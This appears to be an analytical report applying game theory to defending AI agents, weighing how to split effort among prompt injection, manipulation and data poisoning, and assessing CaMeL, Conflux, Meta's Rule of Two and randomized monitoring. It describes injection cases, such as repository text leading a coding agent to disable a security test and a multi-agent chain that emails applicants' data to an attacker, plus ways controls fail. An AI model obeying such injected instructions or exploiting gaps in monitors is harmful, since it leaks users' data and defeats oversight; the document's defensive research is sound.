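Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, work out how much each front adds to the problem. In their model the two sides choose simultaneously, force is costly, and whoever commits more force to a target wins it. Some targets are weakest links, whose loss alone gives the attacker victory. Others belong to best-shot groups, in which the attacker has to win every target. The defender's exposure is

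$$E = (\text{number of weakest-link targets}) + \sum_{\text{best-shot groups } j} \frac{1}{n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of targets in group $j$. The outcome turns on $\alpha = (v_D/v_A)/E$, where $v_D$ and $v_A$ are what success is worth to the defender and the attacker. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the defender's expected payoff is zero and it leaves everything undefended with probability $1-\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the attacker stays away with probability $1-1/\alpha$.

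For an agent whose developer values success twice as much as the attacker does, the formula favors adding layers. Three surfaces with one defense each give an exposure of 3, so $\alpha$ is two-thirds and the defender gives up a third of the time. If the attacker had to beat two separate defenses on each surface, exposure would fall to 1.5, $\alpha$ would rise to 1.33, and the attacker would stay away a quarter of the time. The second layer helps because the attacker has to put force on both, even though the defender puts force on at most one layer of each pair at a time, chosen at random.

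The 2017 version of Kovenock and Roberson's paper reviews related models, including one by Goyal and Vigier in which attacks spread like a computer virus. In that model, the best network design under some conditions is a star with all the defensive resources at its center. An agent already has something like a center, because most of the harm has to pass through the actions the agent can perform, whatever route an attacker takes in.

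### What a shared control is worth

A shared control limits the damage whichever surface the attacker used. Leveling gives a simple test of whether one is worth adopting. Suppose $N$ surfaces receive effort, and halving the attacker's return on any one of them takes one unit. Halving the attacker's best return then takes $N$ units, because the return on every surface has to be halved. A control that halves the damage of any breach has the same effect, so it is worth adopting if it takes fewer than $N$ units.

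In the running example, four units of hardening reduce the worst loss to 2. The alternative is to put units into a shared control first, then use any that remain to even out the losses across surfaces.

| Cost of a control that halves all damage | Left for hardening | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| No control bought | 4 | 2 |
| 1 unit | 3 | 1.26 |
| 2 units | 2 | 1.59 |
| 3 units | 1 | 2 |
| 4 units | 0 | 4 |

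$N$ includes only the surfaces that would otherwise receive effort. A defender with one unit of effort, who would put it all into injection, benefits from a shared control only if it takes less than one unit, so shared controls suit larger budgets. A control also replaces effort only on the surfaces it covers, so one that limits injection and poisoning but not manipulation replaces at most two units.

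OpenAI offers companies a way to judge such controls. An agent's "effective blast radius" is the harm it can still do once its controls are enforced, and its "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing it can do without approval from someone or something else. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent can propose these changes but isn't authorized to merge them. This limit would work equally well if the instruction came from a corrupted memory or a dishonest colleague.

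Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule of thumb. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An email assistant with all three could follow instructions in a spam message and send the contents of the inbox to the attacker. Removing any one property blocks this attack but restricts the assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to real data, or wait for a person to approve each message to a new recipient.

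Of these options, filtering senders protects the agent only against injection, while restricting its data access or outgoing actions also limits the damage from manipulation and poisoning. The Instagram support assistant reportedly had all three properties, since it took requests from strangers and could change the email address on an account. Meta gives no measurements of what the rule prevents or of its drawbacks, and cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

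### Separating instructions from data

Another family of designs controls what untrusted text can influence. Simon Willison proposed the basic pattern in 2023. One model has the tools and plans the work from the user's request, but never sees untrusted content. A second model reads that content and has no tools. An injected instruction can distort the second model's summaries, but it can't make the agent send an email that was not in the plan.

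CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a way to control where data goes. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model writes a short program, and the system labels every value in it with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. This could stop an agent from sending a confidential file to an address that an attacker put in a web page.

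In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They split the tools of a standard test suite among several agents under an orchestrator that passes work to them, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. They compared no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent separately, and their own "multi-CaMeL", which also keeps instructions and data apart when agents exchange messages. Averaged over five models, attackers achieved their goal in 12.9% of attacked tasks with no CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL.

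| Model | Attack success with no CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (refused tasks excluded) | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

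Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and could not add a step when a result required one. Stronger models were less affected. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies in these tests, so both the protection and the performance loss could differ in real use.

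With GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL lowers the attack success rate by 36.1 points and the task completion rate by 53.7 points. If one task in a thousand carries an attack, then by a rough calculation this tradeoff is worthwhile only if the harm from a breach is about 1,500 times the value of a completed task. For Fable 5, the figure is about 4,500 times, because the model already resists most of these attacks. For GPT-5.5, there was no measured gain.

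The test probably makes CaMeL look worse than it is, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large red-teaming exercise with adaptive attackers found successful attacks against every frontier model tested. The case for CaMeL rests mostly on protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a fixed benchmark can't measure.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* that training alone can't provide this kind of guarantee. The same text can appear in two documents, one written by a colleague who is authorized to request an action and one by an outsider who is not. A defense that uses only the text and the user's request must treat both alike, so it either permits an unauthorized action or refuses a legitimate one. Who wrote the document is a fact about the system outside the model. They also prove a converse, that permissions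 alone can't determine which of several authorized actions the user wants.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's own design, Conflux, published in November 2026, allows an action only if every person or agent who influenced it has permission to perform it. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record from a report that Ben wrote, the update goes ahead only if both have permission to edit the record. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers little protection against a manipulative user, whereas Conflux would have refused a hacker who had no right to change someone else's Instagram account. Conflux also treats the model as potentially untrustworthy, so it limits an agent with poisoned training data too, although such an agent could still do any harm that its user has permission to do. It is unknown how much Conflux reduces an agent's usefulness. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim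 about this, and their runs on a standard benchmark covered only tasks that read data without changing anything.

Other 2026 designs extend the approach. CaMeLoT checks properties of the plan before the program runs, and *SPA* (2026) handles agents that persist between requests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the split to agents that operate a computer's screen. It replaces data policies with redundancy and limits on how the planner may call the second model.

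### If the shared control fails

The obvious objection to relying on one control is that every surface loses protection when it breaks. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a case in which CaMeL protected each of three agents and the system still failed. An attacker planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data and the orchestrator summarized it, and both correctly treated it as untrusted. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

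Multi-CaMeL closes that gap but inherits another, because the software that tracks where values come from can miss indirect influence. For example, untrusted data can decide which branch of a program runs, and so what a "trusted" variable contains. Conflux's theorem similarly depends on an accurate record of everyone who influenced the model. *SPA* cautions that designs with detailed rules for each tool depend on people writing those rules correctly and completely.

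The running example shows how often a control can fail and still be worth using. A control that takes one unit leaves three for hardening, which gives a worst loss of 1.26 when the control works and 2.52 when it doesn't. The average stays below 2, the loss without any control, as long as the control fails in fewer than about 59% of breaches. For a control that takes two units, the limit is 26%. These figures assume that failures are random, but an attacker who has found a flaw can use it every time, on every agent that relies on the same control.

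The usual reply is to keep other layers in place. Meta says its rule should supplement other security measures, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining limits outside the model with classifiers that catch some attacks earlier. If an attack has a 10% chance of passing each of two layers, it has a 1% chance of passing both, but only if the layers fail independently. Often they don't, as when a story that leads a model to treat a payment as urgent may also convince the person who has to approve it.

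Layers don't have to receive equal effort, either. Atkinson and Kress (2023), in *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, study an attacker who has to get through an outer and an inner layer. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the attacker's strength at each layer relative to the defender's full effort, and $x$ for the share of effort on the outer layer. The attacker succeeds with probability

$$\frac{s_1}{s_1+x}\times\frac{s_2}{s_2+(1-x)}.$$

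If the defender knows the attacker's strengths against the outer and inner layers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $s_1$ is at least $s_2+1$, the best plan is to put all the effort into the inner layer. For example, suppose the outer layer is the model's resistance to attack, with $s_1 = 1.5$, and the inner one is a permission check, with $s_2 = 0.3$. The attacker succeeds 23% of the time if all the effort goes into the permission check, 28% under an even split and 60% if it all goes into the model. Leveling suits cases where the attacker can choose between surfaces, because the weakest one then matters most. Here the attacker has to beat every layer, which gives the defender a reason to build up the strongest one instead. If neither side can see how the other divides its effort, Atkinson and Kress find that the defender should keep some effort in both layers.

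### When each surface has its own defender

Concentrating effort and sharing controls both assume that someone can decide for the whole system. Bier compared a single defender of two assets with two defenders who each protect one and care only about their own losses. The separate defenders spend more, because each gains by making its own asset less attractive to attackers than the other's. The other defender responds, and the resulting "security race" costs more than the attacks it prevents.

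Suppose the proportional rule from earlier applies to two companies that run similar agents, a breach costs the victim 20 times as much as a unit of effort, and each unit of effort halves an attack's chance of success. A single planner would spend 2.8 units on each agent, and attacks would succeed 14% of the time. Acting separately, each company would spend 3.4 units and attacks would succeed 10% of the time, but the combined cost of effort and losses would rise from 8.5 to 8.7 units. This waste is small, but Bier reports that it can grow without limit as the number of identical defenders increases.

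The developer, the deployer and the tool maker behind a single agent are protecting the same customer, and a breach through the tool can hurt all of them. Varian's weakest-link model seems to describe them better than the race does, and it predicts too little effort rather than too much. Bier also acknowledges that defenders can do too little, giving the example of computer viruses, where one user's precautions protect others and tempt them to do less.

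Bier's model better fits rival companies with similar agents, such as two banks whose assistants face the same fraudsters. It could also fit the parties behind one agent if contracts or courts assigned each loss to whoever controlled the surface where the attack came in. A tool maker liable only for breaches through its own tool would then gain from diverting attackers to the chat window. Bier suggests that insurance can reduce the waste, because an insurer that covers many potential victims gains nothing when an attack moves from one of them to another.

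## The case for randomizing where effort goes

Leveling and concentrating each produce one fixed plan. Leveling makes the attacker's best return as low as a fixed plan can make it, but only if the defender can move small amounts of effort between surfaces. A defender whose only red team must work on one surface at a time can't do this. Fixed plans also fail when effort on a surface has no effect unless it exceeds the attacker's. In both cases an attacker who knows the plan can exploit it, and the defender may do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among plans at random with fixed odds.

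### Why every fixed plan loses a Blotto game

In a Colonel Blotto game, the side that sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. Suppose a defender and an attacker each have six units to divide among injection, manipulation and poisoning, and each wants to win at least two of the three. If the attacker knows the defender will play (2, 2, 2), with the numbers listed in that order, it can win injection and manipulation with (3, 3, 0). If the defender switches to (3, 3, 0), the attacker can win manipulation and poisoning with (0, 4, 2). Against (4, 1, 1), it can win the same two with (0, 3, 3).

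With equal budgets, the attacker can beat any plan by giving up the surface where the defender is strongest and putting more effort than the defender into each of the other two. The attacker's plans have the same weakness. For example, (0, 4, 2) loses to (3, 0, 3). Every plan loses to some other plan, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player loses if the opponent can predict their plan.

The solution is to draw the division at random. For three battlefields and a budget of 1 per side, *Two notes on the blotto game* gives the standard answer, which is to make the force on each battlefield equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 2/3. The three amounts must add up to 1, so one draw might be 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the next 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Against an opponent who draws this way, the chance of winning a battlefield is proportional to the force sent there, up to 2/3. Each unit of force up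 to that limit therefore adds the same chance of winning on any battlefield, and no division of force does better than an even result on average. A player can announce this method without harm, as long as each draw stays secret.

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) reports that Borel and Ville solved the case of three battlefields and equal budgets in 1938, and that Gross and Wagner extended the solution to any number of battlefields in 1950. Brian Roberson published the solution for unequal budgets in 2006.

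### When one side has more to spend

Write $X_W$ for the weaker side's budget, $X_S$ for the stronger side's, and $n$ for the number of battlefields, all equally valuable. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, set out how each side spreads its force when the budgets are not too unequal. The stronger side sends every battlefield a random amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2X_S/n$. The weaker side sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability

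$$1-\frac{X_W}{X_S},$$

and otherwise draws from the same range as the stronger side. Its expected share of the battlefields is

$$\frac{X_W}{2X_S}.$$

The weaker side abandons some battlefields because if it spread its force over all of them, the stronger side could send slightly more to each and win nearly everything. Abandoning some lets the weaker side fight for the rest on equal terms, and it wins half of those. It has to choose at random which ones to abandon, or the stronger side would stop defending them.

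For example, a defender with four units of effort might face an attacker with five across three surfaces. The attacker would send up to 3.33 units to any one surface. The defender would leave any given surface empty 20% of the time and hold 40% of the surfaces on average.

The formula has limits, which Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, states exactly. The ratio $X_W/X_S$ has to be greater than $2/n$ and at most 1. With three surfaces, the weaker side needs more than two-thirds of the stronger side's budget, but with eight surfaces a little over a quarter is enough. Below that range, down to a ratio of $1/(n-1)$, the weaker side abandons each battlefield with probability $1-2/n$ and wins a share of

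$$\frac{2}{n}-\frac{2X_S}{n^2X_W}.$$

A defender with three units of effort against an attacker with five would hold, on average, 29.6% of three surfaces. If the attacker could put more effort into every surface at once than the defender has in total, the defender would hold none.

The classic game also assumes that unspent force is worthless, so both sides spend everything. Roberson and Kvasov let players keep what they don't spend, and found that the stronger side may hold back. If the battlefields are worth 12.5 units in total and the weaker side has four units to spend, the stronger side spends only five, even if it has eight. A lab with far more resources than its attackers would have no reason to spend them all on a contest of this kind.

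These solutions are harder to use than a single list of priorities. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Allocation in Strategic Adversarial Interactions*, think this complexity is largely why control engineers have neglected Blotto games in favor of simpler models such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A more basic problem for AI agents is that the larger force may not always win. Chowdhury and colleagues also describe a "lottery" version of the game, in which each side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the total force there. In the only equilibrium of that version, both sides divide their budgets evenly and neither randomizes. A small advantage in force brings only a small advantage in the odds, so the attacker gains little by committing slightly more than the defender to two surfaces and giving up the third.

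Some agent defenses resemble the winner-take-all version of Blotto. A permission check, for instance, either blocks an action or lets it through. A model's trained resistance to injection is closer to the lottery version, because attack success rates usually lie between 0% and 100% and more effort lowers them gradually. The Blotto argument for randomizing is therefore weakest for red teams' main work, which is finding attacks for the model to train on.

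### Committing to odds that the attacker knows

In a Stackelberg security game, unlike in Blotto, the attacker chooses a single target after learning how likely the defender is to protect each one, but without knowing which ones the defender has randomly selected.

In the standard form that Kim and colleagues describe, each target has four payoffs: what each side gets if the attacker finds the target covered, and what each side gets if the attacker finds it uncovered. It makes no difference which other targets the defender covered. Write $U^c_t$ and $U^u_t$ for the attacker's payoffs at target $t$ when it is covered and uncovered. If the defender covers it with probability $c_t$, the attacker's expected return is

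$$c_t\,U^c_t+(1-c_t)\,U^u_t.$$

The attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender anticipates this when choosing the probability of covering each target. These probabilities can add up to no more than the number of targets the defender can cover at once.

Suppose the defender in the running example has one team instead of four units of effort. In each period the team can close one surface, so that every attack there fails, but the surface reopens when the team moves on. If the team always closes injection, an attacker who knows this will choose manipulation or poisoning and cause a loss of 4. Closing either of those would leave injection open, with a loss of 8, so no fixed choice that the attacker can see will bring the loss below 4.

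The defender can do better by drawing the surface at random. The best odds give the attacker the same return everywhere:

$$8(1-c_1)=4(1-c_2)=4(1-c_3), \qquad c_1+c_2+c_3=1.$$

The solution is to close injection 60% of the time and each of the other surfaces 20% of the time.

| Plan for one team | Return from injection | From manipulation | From poisoning | Attacker's best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
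| Always close injection | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal odds (33% each) | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Odds of 60%, 20% and 20% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The defender could publish these odds and still lose an average of only 3.2 per attack. Equal odds, though, would be worse than a fixed plan because they would leave injection open too often. The gain from randomizing is larger with two teams. A fixed plan would still leave open one surface worth 4 to the attacker, while closing injection 80% of the time and each of the others 60% of the time would reduce the attacker's average return on every surface to 1.6.

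These figures hold only if the attacker can't see the draw. An attacker who could tell which surface was closed would get 4 in the 60% of periods when injection was closed and 8 in the rest, for an average of 5.6. If only some attackers can see the draw, odds of 60%, 20% and 20% beat the fixed plan as long as those attackers make fewer than a third of the attacks.

An attacker can find out which surface is closed by trying all three, so the defender has to make a new random choice before attackers can probe them all. A red team whose fixes go out with each new version of a model might choose again only every few weeks, which would give attackers plenty of time. A monitoring system that randomly selects some of the agent's actions for a resource-intensive check makes a new choice for every action, so attackers can learn from earlier attempts only how likely an action is to be checked.

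Security games also assume that protection ends when the defender moves on. That is true of a police patrol, but a repaired tool stays repaired. A lab that picks a new surface at random each month may therefore build up defenses on all of them, and would again have to decide how to divide its effort. Randomizing seems better suited to monitoring, auditing and inspection than to hardening.

Even there, random checks give little protection if attackers lose nothing when they fail. At 60% coverage, an attacker who keeps trying needs 2.5 attempts on average to get through. But if attacking a closed surface carried a penalty of 10.5, perhaps through a ban or prosecution, a single team could make attacks on all three surfaces unprofitable by closing injection 44% of the time and each of the others 28% of the time. Someone who hides instructions in a web page probably has little to lose from a failed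 attempt, while a customer with a verified account may have more.

Iqbal and colleagues, who derive exact odds for any number of assets, caution that models of this type assume that the attacker observes the defender's commitment and that each side knows the other's payoffs. Small departures from these assumptions, such as noisy observation, can sometimes reverse the usual predictions. The running example is less sensitive to what the attacker knows about the odds. It is zero-sum, and every surface offers the attacker the same 3.2, so misjudging the odds doesn't change how well the attacker does. The defender would still choose the wrong odds if it misjudged the losses.

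### When randomizing gains nothing

A defender who can divide effort finely gains nothing from randomizing if each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Suppose the defender in the original running example tosses a coin each period to decide whether to spend one unit or three on injection. The expected loss is 4 with one unit and 1 with three, which averages 2.5. Spending two units every period takes the same effort on average but leaves a loss of only 2. The fixed plan does better because dropping from two units to one adds 2 to the loss, while going from two to three saves only 1.

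The same is true on every surface. In symbols, if $x_i$ is random and effort has diminishing returns, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_i(x_i)] \;\ge\; L_i(\mathbb{E}[x_i]).$$

The defender can therefore replace any random plan with its average, which fits the same budget and doesn't raise the expected loss on any surface. So in a zero-sum game, the best fixed plan is at least as good as any random one, even if the attacker never sees which plan was drawn. In the running example, leveling leaves a return of 2. If the defender drew one surface at random and put all four units there, the return would be 3.3 even with the best choice of probabilities.

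The argument fails when effort has no effect below a minimum amount. In the earlier example, where two units cut a surface's loss to a quarter and anything less did nothing, every fixed allocation of four units left the attacker a return of at least 4. If the defender spends two units on each of two randomly chosen surfaces, picking injection 93% of the time and each of the others 53% of the time, the attacker's best return falls to 2.4.

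Divisibility matters in more complex models too. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2026) study players who send soldiers to several battlefields and then play a further game on each one, with payoffs that depend on how many soldiers are there. For an AI agent, the game on the injection surface might be one where the attacker chooses where to hide an instruction and the defender chooses which documents to scan most carefully.

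In the version of the game closest to defending an agent, only the defender has soldiers to allocate, and the result on the worst battlefield decides the outcome. If soldiers are divisible and the payoffs change smoothly with the number of soldiers, this game has an equilibrium in which the defender keeps a fixed allocation and both sides randomize only within the battlefields. If soldiers are indivisible, the defender may have to randomize the allocation as well.

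Afiouni and colleagues note that fixed allocations can be easier to use in security work, where randomizing may be impractical or unwelcome. But they leave random allocations of divisible soldiers to future work, so their result doesn't show that a fixed allocation is always best. The result also depends on measuring the outcome by the worst battlefield. If the outcome is instead the sum over all battlefields, an equilibrium with a fixed allocation may not exist, even when only the defender allocates soldiers.

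The odds are practical to compute, at least for games of moderate size. With 40 battlefields and armies of 150 and 100 indivisible soldiers, Afiouni and colleagues' learning algorithm took about nine minutes, compared with an hour and a half for a standard method. With 50 battlefields and armies of 200 and 100, the learning algorithm took over two and a half hours, and the standard method had not produced an answer after seven. These games were artificial. The researchers also tried a security-inspired example with three battlefields, but nothing based on AI agents. A game modeling an agent with a handful of attack surfaces would be easy to solve by comparison, but no one knows the payoffs.

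### Proposals for AI systems

Kim and colleagues propose security games for three problems in AI safety: auditing training feedback, assigning evaluators and deploying models. They test none of these numerically, but they identify obstacles to each.

The proposal on feedback addresses a form of poisoning in which annotators deliberately submit false judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers train models partly on these judgments, and in research that Kim and colleagues review, corrupting 1–5% of them was enough to shift a model's outputs meaningfully. An auditor can recheck only some of the judgments, and annotators may learn which kinds tend to be rechecked. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest random audits that focus on the data with the most influence on the model.

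Suppose an auditor can recheck 500 of the 1,000 most influential judgments. If the auditor always rechecks the same kinds, a dishonest annotator who learns which kinds can put every false judgment in the other 500. Drawing the 500 at random after the annotators have submitted their work gives each false judgment a 50% chance of being caught. An annotator who submits ten false judgments then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance that none are caught.

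To choose the best odds, the auditor needs to know how much each false judgment would change the model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to estimate from noisy data, especially if annotators collude or the dataset changes over time. Other open questions are how to account for annotators who see part of the audit pattern and what the method can guarantee against weaker attackers.

The proposal on evaluation is the closest to dividing a red team's effort. It assigns scarce human and AI reviewers to different areas. Errors may be more common in coding, for example, but more harmful in medicine. The game would set the probability of sending each kind of reviewer to each area to red-team the model.

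The obstacles here are mostly about measurement. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters, which an average error rate can hide. Human reviewers, AI reviewers and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to compare the value of these methods. Many tasks combine several skills, so they don't divide neatly into separate targets. Developers also have only limited records of attacks to learn attackers' preferences from.

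The third use is to decide which model should handle which task when a company runs several models of varying cost and reliability. Attackers may find the tasks assigned to the weaker models, or problems may arise in those tasks by chance. The company would have to assign tasks in real time, often before it knew how risky each model was, and new kinds of tasks could quickly change the payoffs.

Of these proposals, auditing seems to fit a security game best. The auditor either rechecks a judgment or doesn't, the annotator has to act before the auditor randomly picks which judgments to recheck, and the developer can dismiss an annotator who is caught. Red teaming before a release meets fewer of these conditions. Attackers usually arrive after the red team has finished, when they can test the released system themselves, and the developer may have no way to punish them.

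### Whether people play this way

Randomizing limits the defender's expected loss even if real attackers don't calculate mixed strategies. In the running example, odds of 60%, 20% and 20% limit that loss to 3.2 however the attacker chooses a surface, as long as the attacker can't see the draw. A more serious objection is that defenders may not randomize well, because people are bad at being unpredictable.

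Chowdhury and colleagues had 128 Purdue University students play Blotto games in which one side divided 200 tokens among eight boxes and the other divided 120. In the winner-take-all version, the theory predicts that the weaker side will leave each box empty 40% of the time and win 30% of the boxes. The weaker players did leave some boxes empty, and they won 29%. Only 0.5% of all allocations exceeded 50 tokens, the most that either side should send to one box.

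Individual students were more predictable than these averages suggest. When they faced a randomly chosen opponent each round, students with the larger budget put exactly the same number of tokens in a box as in the previous round 52% of the time, and students with the smaller budget did so 36% of the time. Both groups also tended to put more tokens in boxes they had just won. A red team might similarly tend to return to the surface where it last found something.

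When the same two students met in every round, the share of unchanged allocations fell to about 18% for the stronger side and 24% for the weaker side. In general, players who varied their allocations more also won more. *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* likewise found that less predictable players did better than those who tended to repeat similar strategies. People seem to randomize more when an opponent can exploit their habits, but they don't reach the theoretical ideal.

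Chowdhury and colleagues' students also played the lottery version, in which the best plan is a fixed, even split. Students who split their tokens unevenly did worse in this version but generally did better in the winner-take-all version. In the experiment, as in theory, whether a defender should vary its effort depends on how effort turns into success.

People who play only once are much further from equilibrium. *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) reports two tournaments, one for students and one for newspaper readers, with a total of 6,533 plans for dividing 120 troops among six battlefields. About 11% of participants chose an even split, which won only 2.1 to 2.3 battlefields on average. The same plan came first in both tournaments. It sent 2, 31, 31, 31, 23 and 2 troops to the six battlefields and won about 3.8 of them on average.

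In equilibrium, every plan in use would have scored the same. The winning plan did better because other people were predictable. It sent 31 troops where many people sent 30, and 2 to the battlefield at each end, where many people sent one or none. A defender who knew attackers' habits this well could do better than the theoretical odds, but would be exposed if those habits changed.

The tournaments were not a direct test of the classic game. Both sides lost a battlefield if they tied there, a rule that *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) examines in detail. Participants were also competing for the highest score in a large group, which rewards risky plans.

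Some attackers in Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta's weakest-link experiment attacked only one target. This departed from the equilibrium of one version of the game, but it matches the assumption in security games that an attacker chooses a single target.

### Random patrols in practice

Defenders can avoid falling into habits by letting software make the random choices. According to Kim and colleagues, Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have used security games to plan patrols or assign limited staff. The Coast Guard's system used a "quantal response" model, in which attackers are more likely to choose better targets but sometimes make mistakes. These deployments show that schedules based on game theory are not too strange or complicated for large organizations to use.

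The three deployments are weaker evidence that randomizing prevents attacks. Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, and cite two benefit-cost studies from 2020. But those savings could come from using boats and staff more efficiently, without any change in how many attacks succeed. Attacks on airports and ports are also rare, so an estimate of the harm prevented would depend heavily on assumptions about what attackers would otherwise have done. Milind Tambe, one of the proposal's four authors, co-wrote papers on all three deployments, but other researchers wrote the benefit-cost studies.

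Even a well-supported saving would not transfer directly to AI agents. Airport police can change their patrols every day, and an attacker who runs into one may go to prison, whereas someone attacking an agent can often try again at once from another account. But if attacks on agents are frequent, a developer could test random checks far more easily than an airport can. It could inspect some of the agent's actions on a fixed schedule and others at random, then compare how many attacks got through. Kim and colleagues call for realistic testbeds but don't propose this comparison.

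## Keeping the allocation secret or making it public

A defender who chooses at random what to check can publish the probabilities but has to hide each selection. A developer can hide or publish four things: how it divides its effort among surfaces, which surface or action a random check will cover next, which weaknesses it has found but not fixed, and how its defenses work. Whether it is best to publish differs among the four. For example, a developer might announce that half its red team works on injection and publish the design of its permission checks, but keep secret what it will audit today and an unfixed flaw in the agent's memory.

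### Steering and deterring attackers

In the running example, leveling leaves a return of 2 on every surface, and hiding the plan would not lower it. An attacker who cannot see the plan can pick one of the three surfaces with equal odds. The defender's best reply is to put two units on injection and one on each of the others, so the average loss is still 2.

The same holds in any zero-sum game where the defender can divide effort finely and each extra unit achieves less than the one before. If $q_i$ is the chance that the attacker picks surface $i$, then

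$$\min_x \max_i L_i(x_i) \;=\; \max_q \min_x \sum_i q_i L_i(x_i).$$

The left side is the defender's loss when the attacker sees the division, and the right side is the loss when the attacker chooses without seeing it. Secrecy helps only against attackers who reason badly. If they all assumed the agent was undefended and attacked injection, a hidden plan with all four units on injection would cut the loss to 0.5, but the loss would be 4 if they guessed the plan.

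When the attacker and defender value the surfaces differently, the defender can do better by publicly committing to an allocation before the attacker moves. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that a defender who moves at the same time as the attacker can only play a best response to what the attacker does. Committing first lets the defender choose an allocation that is not a best response, if it leads the attacker to act in a way that suits the defender.

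Bier and colleagues found that the defender prefers a public allocation in their model, where the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. The earlier example of a surface that is "too secure" shows why this can happen. The team could make manipulation harder at no cost, but when attackers could see the defenses, its best choice was to stop while 72% of attempts still succeeded. That kept some attackers away from poisoning, where a breach does more damage, and left an expected loss of 5.8.

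If attackers can't see the defenses, they have no reason to believe that the team stopped there. They also can't switch to poisoning in response to changes they can't see, so the team gains by making manipulation as hard as it can. Attackers expect this and turn to poisoning. If the lowest success rate the team can reach for manipulation is 10%, the expected loss is 8.4.

Secret defenses also fail to deter attackers. Suppose an attacker could earn 3 from a phishing campaign, and the defender has reduced the expected gain from attacking any surface of the agent to 2. An attacker who knows this will choose phishing, but one who believes the agent is undefended expects to earn 8 from injection and will attack the agent instead. That attack causes an expected loss of 2, which announcing the defenses would have prevented.

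Bier's result assumes that attackers observe the defenses perfectly, which Bier considers reasonable for things like costly building work. It also assumes that the attackers don't include hackers who target the most secure systems for the challenge, whom a public boast about security could attract. Finally, it assumes that attackers learn nothing about what the defender values from where it spends. This is doubtful for an AI developer, whose spending may well reveal something it would rather hide.

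### When spending points to a weakness

Powell analyzed this problem in 2007, in a model where the defender knows how vulnerable each site is and the attacker doesn't. Spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the loss if it is attacked, but the attacker may infer from the spending that the site is a good target. Powell found that this risk generally outweighs the benefit when an extra unit of effort achieves no more at the more vulnerable sites than elsewhere. The defender then "pools", allocating its resources the same way however vulnerable the sites are, so the attacker learns nothing from the allocation.

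For example, suppose two surfaces look alike, but an attack would cause an expected loss of 8 on one and 4 on the other. The attacker knows that one is weaker but thinks each is equally likely to be the weaker one. The defender has half a unit of effort, and a full unit would halve the loss on either surface.

| Use of half a unit | Loss on the weaker surface | Loss on the stronger surface | Attacker's choice | Expected loss |
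|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, all on the weaker | 5.66 | 4 | The weaker | 5.66 |
| Visible, split evenly | 6.73 | 3.36 | Either, at even odds | 5.05 |
| Hidden, all on the weaker | 5.66 | 4 | Either, at even odds | 4.83 |

The defender does best to focus its effort on the weaker surface and keep this secret, because the effort achieves most there and the attacker has to guess where it went. If the defender can't hide its allocation, it should split the effort evenly, even though half then goes to the stronger surface.

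The case for secrecy disappears as the budget grows. With a budget of one full unit, visible spending on the weaker surface brings both losses to 4, so it no longer matters whether the attacker knows which surface was weaker. Hidden spending also gives 4, and an even split gives 4.24. A visible even split is better than visible spending on the weaker surface only when the budget is below about 0.83 units.

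This reversal fits an exception that Powell allows. If the more vulnerable site is easier to protect at the margin, the defender may do better to protect it openly. The weaker surface in the example is easier to protect in this sense, since the first unit removes a loss of 4 there and only 2 on the other surface. If each unit instead removed a loss of 2 from either surface, spending half a unit visibly on the weaker surface would leave a loss of 7, compared with 5.5 under an even split. The even split would remain better at every budget below two units.

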